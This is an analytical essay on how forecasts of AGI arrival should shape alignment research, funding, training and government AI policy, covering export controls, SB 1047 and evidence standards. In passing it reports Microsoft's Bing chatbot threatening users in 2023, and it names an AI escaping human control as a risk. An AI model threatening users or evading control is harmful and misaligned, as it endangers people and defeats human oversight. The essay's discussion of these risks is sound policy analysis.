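Unlike a student choosing whether to take a degree, a funder can divide its money between timelines, which makes errors about leverage less harmful. Suppose each project pays off in only one of Levin's four periods, and each doubling of spending on a period adds the same amount of benefit. The best share for each period is then its importance multiplied by its leverage, so the second column of Levin's table is also the best budget.

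If the funder uses multipliers of two and a half when the true ones are three and a third, it gives the period before 2029 about 32 percent of the budget instead of 44, a loss equivalent to wasting 4 percent of the money. If it follows the 44 percent plan but leverage is the same in every period, the loss is equivalent to wasting 26 percent. A rough estimate of leverage is therefore good enough, but it is worth some effort to resolve whether leverage differs between periods at all.

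The calculation is too pessimistic if the same work is useful in more than one period. Forethought notes that work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. It adds that some work for long timelines has to start now, so funders can't always leave the less urgent projects until later.

### Wentworth's claim

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the date of AGI matters to researchers only if it is very close. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best existing idea for making AI safe would take at most about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or 100. He put the threshold for recruitment and training at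 about five years. His argument resembles Brundage's case against more timeline research but is about which problems to study.

The best replies concern what AGI will look like. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI arrives within ten years, it is more likely to resemble present models. Methods for understanding how today's models work internally might fail completely on a different design. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise concludes that safety research on current AI methods is more likely to be useful if timelines are short.

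Wentworth agreed that AGI's design matters but thought researchers should ask about it directly, since the arrival date is only correlated with the design. Adam Jermyn answered that the date can be informative in itself. If the world lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take longer, and someone might invent a more efficient design in the meantime. Jermyn is right that the two questions can't be fully separated, but a researcher with a good forecast of the design would have much less use for the date.

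Another commenter, sudo, objected that some research, such as defining what an agent is, becomes useful only after long work. Wentworth replied that good basic research solves problems that many approaches share, so it should produce useful results along the way. That may be true of the best basic research, but it is optimistic because a researcher can't always tell in advance which projects will turn out that way.

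jacob_cannell thought the date should affect who does research at all. Engineers had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers flew, so by then it was too late for a theorist to have much influence. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the important theory probably exists already, and someone who needs five years to produce useful research may be too late. If it is less than five years away, it may be best to become an engineer.

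Zach Stein-Perlman worried that readers would extend the claim from alignment research to everything else, even though people in policy find timelines quite relevant to their decisions. Asked for examples, another commenter cited proposals such as buying up chip companies. Wentworth thought timelines mattered even for these only if AGI was less than about five years away, because new companies would soon replace those bought.

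Wentworth's argument was stronger in 2022, when most forecasters were very confident that AGI was more than 18 months away. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Someone who accepts that forecast is inside Wentworth's 18-month limit and, by his rule, should be putting the best existing ideas into practice, while someone who agrees with Ord should mostly keep looking for better ones. The difference between 30 years and 100 may still not matter to a researcher, but the present dispute is largely about whether AI will arrive in one year or 12. Wentworth also accepted that faster implementation would shorten the limit, so AI that speeds up engineering gives researchers a little longer to look for better ideas.

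### Which research choices change with the date

| Choice | Effect of an earlier date | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Study present models | More valuable | Whether dangerous AI will resemble them |
| Put the best existing safety methods into use | More urgent | The chance of arrival within about 18 months |
| Train new researchers | Less valuable | The chance of arrival within about five years |
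| Build up AI safety research in China | Less valuable | Whether China is likely to lead by the time AI arrives |
| Start theoretical work that takes ten years | Less valuable | The chance of arrival within ten years, and the value of unfinished work |

A directional forecast is enough to tell whether each option becomes more or less valuable. It is enough to choose between two options only if their values were already close, or if the one that gains value was already ahead.

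How much effort should go into training people can depend heavily on when AGI is expected. Dickens adapted the model from money to labour, which recruitment and training increased by 20 percent a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to only recruit and train until then, and to start research afterwards. That plan would be disastrous if AGI arrived in 2030. Few people would follow it literally, but it shows why advice about training from a few years ago needs to be recalculated rather than slightly corrected.

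The distribution can be used to discount the value of ten-year projects. Suppose a project starts in January 2027 and is useful only if transformative AI has not arrived ten years later. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives a 24 percent chance that it will not have arrived by then, and Ord's implies slightly more than 50 percent. To be the better choice, the project's benefit if AI has not arrived must therefore be more than about four times that of a project with immediate benefits on Kokotajlo's timeline, and about twice on Ord's. Both should support a project with ten times the benefit, but they should disagree about one with three times the benefit, and a better forecast would be useful in that case.

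This assumes that unfinished research is worthless. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, because AIs could later continue the work people had started. Even a very incomplete theory would help people tell those AIs what to work on and rely less on the AIs' own judgement. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to the post, accepts that half a paper is probably better than nothing but thinks short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. If unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value, then on Kokotajlo's timeline the completed project would need to be worth a little over three times as much as the immediate alternative, instead of four times.

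Charbel-Raphaël also warns that the early theory might be wrong, in which case handing it to AI researchers could entrench a bad idea. Unfinished work would then have negative value, and the project's potential benefit would have to be more than four times as large.

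## How governments have acted before the evidence was settled

Researchers and funders can change their plans whenever forecasts change, but a government writes its decision into rules that companies and other countries plan around, which makes a badly chosen number harder to correct. The United States has nonetheless made several large decisions about AI with only a general idea of where the technology was heading.

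### Chip exports to China

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had given the forecast behind the policy, predicting that computing, biotechnology and clean energy would be particularly important "over the coming decade" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He did not say when AI would reach any level of ability or estimate how much it would add to a country's military power.

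Sullivan also said that the United States, which had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials therefore no longer had to estimate how large a lead was enough. They mainly had to know which measures would widen it, and a directional forecast is much more useful for that.

Export controls reduce American companies' sales and may push China to build its own chip industry, so no government wants the largest possible lead regardless of these drawbacks. If computing is going to matter more, the best controls are probably tighter than before, but the forecast doesn't show how much tighter. Officials still had to decide which chips to restrict. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether "a broader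 or different scope of control" was needed, and set a deadline for comments two months after the first restrictions took effect.

The rule also relied on evidence of what China was already doing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles and to monitor its citizens. China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so exporters often could not tell where a chip would end up. The rule therefore covered whole classes of chips and not just particular buyers. The decision depended much less on the forecast because the United States would have had a reason to keep these chips out of weapons laboratories even if computing had become no more important after 2022.

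The results of chip controls are hard to judge. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the controls a "modest intervention" in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They consider the controls far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

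Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't test whether the rule achieved its own aim, since China's armed forces could be short of chips even if Chinese companies had models nearly as good as America's. A small gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how small it would have been without them. But if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, the controls have not produced a lead of several years.

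### The AI Diffusion Framework

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its chip export controls to most of the world. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes a rule that barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, exempted 18 allies, and capped exports to about 120 other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added controls on the weights of some advanced models that their developers had not openly released. Kumar and Manning report that the threshold for these controls was 10²⁶ operations.

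Officials could decide how to treat allies and adversaries by ranking countries by how much they trusted them, but they needed a specific amount for the countries in between.

Officials could agree that more compute makes models more dangerous and still not know what cap to set on a country's chips. Suppose, using invented figures, that they want to stop the country from training a dangerous model within 100 days, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in that time. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, the cap should be just under 29,000 chips. If it takes 10²⁵, the cap should be about 2,900, and if it takes 10²⁷, about 290,000.

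The right cap would also change quickly. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a cap of 29,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,600 after three years. Over the same period, hospitals, universities and businesses in the capped countries would probably want more chips. Officials would therefore have had to forecast both danger and legitimate demand, and keep revising those forecasts.

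The caps in the AI diffusion rule were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before the May 15 compliance deadline. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the government told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

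Neither of those reasons depends on a forecast being wrong. Someone could accept everything the Biden administration believed about the growth of AI and still think the rule would do too much harm to trade and alliances. Better forecasts of compute might have produced better caps, but they probably would not have saved the rule. Its detail may have made it easier to attack, since about 120 governments each had a specific limit to complain about.

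### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to send safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

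Newsom (2024) vetoed California's SB 1047 without disputing the direction of the forecast. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he wrote that AI's capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that because it relied on the cost and computation of training, it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also impose strict standards on a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

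Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, complained in a reply published by the California State Senate that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms can both be true if training compute is a poor guide to danger, because the bill would then have covered some safe models and missed some dangerous ones. But regulating the dangerous models it caught could still have been useful, and the ones it missed are a reason to add another test.

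Newsom wanted any law to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others to produce one. Such a study could help a legislature decide where to set a threshold or how strict to be. It would help less with Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how people use a model, because that complaint is about the law's design.

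A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses training compute to decide which models it covers. So he accepted an imperfect measure of danger once the law attached lighter duties to it.

Wiener warned that the veto of SB 1047 left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. No AI catastrophe occurred in California before SB 53 became law, but that is weak evidence that waiting was safe. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 2 percent a year, a year without one would have been 98 percent likely.

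### How much evidence a government should demand

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) discuss several calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, including Newsom's veto. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but think that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and can stop them from passing rules that would produce better evidence.

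Casper and colleagues compare the debate over AI regulation with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In both cases, companies encouraged doubt to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because technology companies fund much of the research and control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, researchers wanted to know why, but Microsoft never published a report on the incident.

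The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because much of the evidence on the worst risks from AI does not exist yet. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to ignore existing evidence.

Governments have also acted on false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Measuring how often early warnings are right would require a full list of them, including the ones people have forgotten because nothing happened.

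Casper and colleagues make a better argument with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those flights encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. But such a short record is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 5 percent, nine safe flights would still have been 63 percent likely (0.95⁹). At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent.

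People who want a higher standard of evidence are mostly worried about policies that are expensive or hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues quote an article by 17 researchers who ask for strong evidence when governments pursue "highly committal policy". They also quote Martin Casado, an investor, who wants to know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems before governments depart from existing rules. (They point out that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies, which is a reason to read the article carefully but doesn't make it wrong.)

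Kapoor and Narayanan also think a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts something because of harm that has not happened yet, when the burden falls on people who would not cause the harm themselves, and when officials bypass the normal legislative process. They fear that governments trying to limit AI would have to restrict more and more research and publication. Nuclear treaties were partly enforceable because weapons require enriched uranium, but nothing similar limits the spread of AI methods.

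### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, while process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule would reduce that ignorance.

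They propose 15 goals of this kind. One is a government institute to study AI risks and test systems. Nine would require developers to register or document something:

- the existence of each advanced model, and its intended uses and basic features
- the results of internal and independent risk assessments, and plans to reduce the risks
- how people use the model after release, and how the developer protects it
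- how much computing power the developer uses, and how it could shut the model down.

Of two more, one would make the documents available to regulators and, in redacted form, to the public. The other would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had met 14 of the 15 at least in part as of February 2025, while Britain had met only one. None of the seven governments they examined let courts compare developers' documents.

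They argue that documentation has to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opponent in court. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant, and a poor assessment may count against it.

Critics object that these duties are a burden and could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if a government regulates more strictly because of the information, evidence-based policy is working as it should. Their reply is convincing for registration and incident reports, but independent assessments of a complex model cost much more, so process rules can still be expensive.

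Both sides would ask for less evidence when a measure imposes little burden and is easy to undo, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. The break-even rule also implies a lower standard of evidence for such measures.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that use of the break-even rule if it required a probability of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that such probabilities have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. For AI catastrophes, there is no record of similar events and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates of the probability often differ by a factor of ten or more.

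Governments that act early on AI risks may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* gives two reasons why the dilemma is severe for AI. Tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave afterwards, and companies know more about their models than governments do.

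That article, from December 2026, summarises advice from a new *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide suggests that governments focus less on predicting harm and more on making society less vulnerable to it. They can fix weaknesses before anything goes wrong, contain any harm that occurs, and stay flexible enough to change course as they learn.

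A hospital, for example, could keep offline copies of its records and practise working without its computers. If these precautions halve the damage from each cyberattack, they halve the hospital's expected losses from attacks, whether AI causes one or ten extra attacks a decade. An official could therefore compare these precautions with another of the same cost without estimating the number of attacks.

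Deciding whether the precautions are worth their cost does require a rough idea of how often attacks will happen. If they cost €1 million a year and save €20 million per attack, they are worthwhile if the hospital expects an attack at least once every 20 years. If criminals already attack hospitals that often without AI, the precautions are justified before anyone estimates how much AI will add. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders better, which would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

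This approach works best for harms that a society can survive and repair. It offers much less protection against an AI system that escapes human control, because society may be unable to recover. Anyone who takes that risk seriously still has to judge whether it is likely enough to justify measures specifically to prevent it.

### Which policies can wait for observed effects

Sarma and colleagues sort policies into those that are useful on any timeline and those that make sense only on some. They also advise adjusting jobs policy as job losses appear, which adds a third group.

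| Policy | Examples | What a government needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Technical experts in government, tests of AI systems, forums for international coordination | That very capable AI is a serious possibility |
| Dependent on a timeline | Strict safety requirements in the near term | Roughly when such AI will arrive |
| Tied to observed effects | Help for workers who lose their jobs | That the effects have begun, and how fast they are growing |

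CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses a similar method to find policies for the first group. It describes five futures for Europe, including one dominated by a few large companies and one with an arms race between the United States and China, and selects 20 policies that do well in all of them. The method can only show that a policy is useful in the futures it considers.

The third group still depends on a forecast, even though officials respond to what they can see. Sarma and colleagues rightly give a "wait-and-see approach" to jobs as an example of a policy that assumes a long timeline, because waiting works only if job losses are slow enough to leave time for a response.

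Suppose ten million people will lose their jobs to AI at a steady rate, and the government needs six months to notice and another two years to pass a law and set up a system to pay them support. The table uses these invented figures to show how many people would lose their jobs before the first payment.

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Government starts building when it notices | System is already in place |
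|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 5 years | 5 million | 1 million |
| 2 years | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| 1 year | 10 million | 5 million |

A government that waits to act will help most people in time if the job losses take ten years, but nobody if they take two. Statistics from before the losses begin may not show how fast they will come. Kapoor and Narayanan note that American unemployment was still below 5 percent in the spring of 2026, and that employment was rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. They take this as support for their view that change will be slow, but people who expect AI to automate most office work suddenly would also expect little unemployment until then.

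A government can solve this by splitting the policy in two. It can pass the law and build the payment system now, then start paying only when job losses reach a stated level. Suppose the preparation costs $2 billion, and each person who has to wait for support suffers $10,000 of avoidable harm. In the two-year case, preparing early spares 7.5 million people the wait and avoids $75 billion of harm. If that case is the only reason to prepare, the government needs to believe only that its probability is above about 3 percent, and doesn't need to know which year the job losses will come.

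A government needs to consider what kind of help to prepare for people who lose their jobs to AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining may not work if AI quickly takes over a wide range of office jobs, because there may be no comparable new jobs to train for. Payments to people without work would help whether jobs disappeared quickly or slowly, so they are a better choice for a government that can't tell which to expect.

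### Agreement between people with different timelines

*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* appeared in the same month and describe very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In July 2025 some of the people behind the two essays met at a workshop, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

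The two groups published a joint statement that November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, although only the *AI 2027* group thought that using AI to do AI research was likely to cause an explosion in capabilities.

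People who expected superhuman AI soon and people who expected slow change had different reasons for wanting experts in government. The first group thought experts were needed to recognise superhuman AI in time, while the second thought they could help with fraud, cyberattacks and the adoption of useful products. The two groups can support a policy that has a good effect in both futures without agreeing on which one is coming.

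It is much harder to agree on a policy that would help in one future and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition and more openly released models, because they fear concentrated power and think widely available AI helps defenders. They acknowledge that the same policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but in their view it would make the dangers of ordinary AI worse.

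They add that compromise is "unlikely to work" on such questions. For example, suppose that restricting open models brings a gain of 30 if superintelligence is coming and a loss of 10 if it isn't. The restriction is then worthwhile if the probability of superintelligence is above 25 percent. A half-restriction that brings half the gain and half the loss is never the best choice, because doing nothing is better below that threshold and restricting fully is better above it. A compromise could be best if the first half of the restriction brought most of the gain, but nobody can assume that it would.

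Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. Being ready to change course is sensible for most policies, but a government can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The joint statement mostly covers the next few years, before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but in November 2025 they all thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* group has since moved its forecasts earlier and now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, while Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose extraordinary restrictions. They can still agree about audits and whistleblowers, but that doesn't settle whether to slow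 down.

Agreement doesn't guarantee action either. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the federal government even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both groups support. They blame the many points at which American legislation can be blocked. Making society more resilient takes new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with an executive order. A government that struggles to pass laws may therefore end up using such restrictions, which are the measures that people with different timelines disagree about most.
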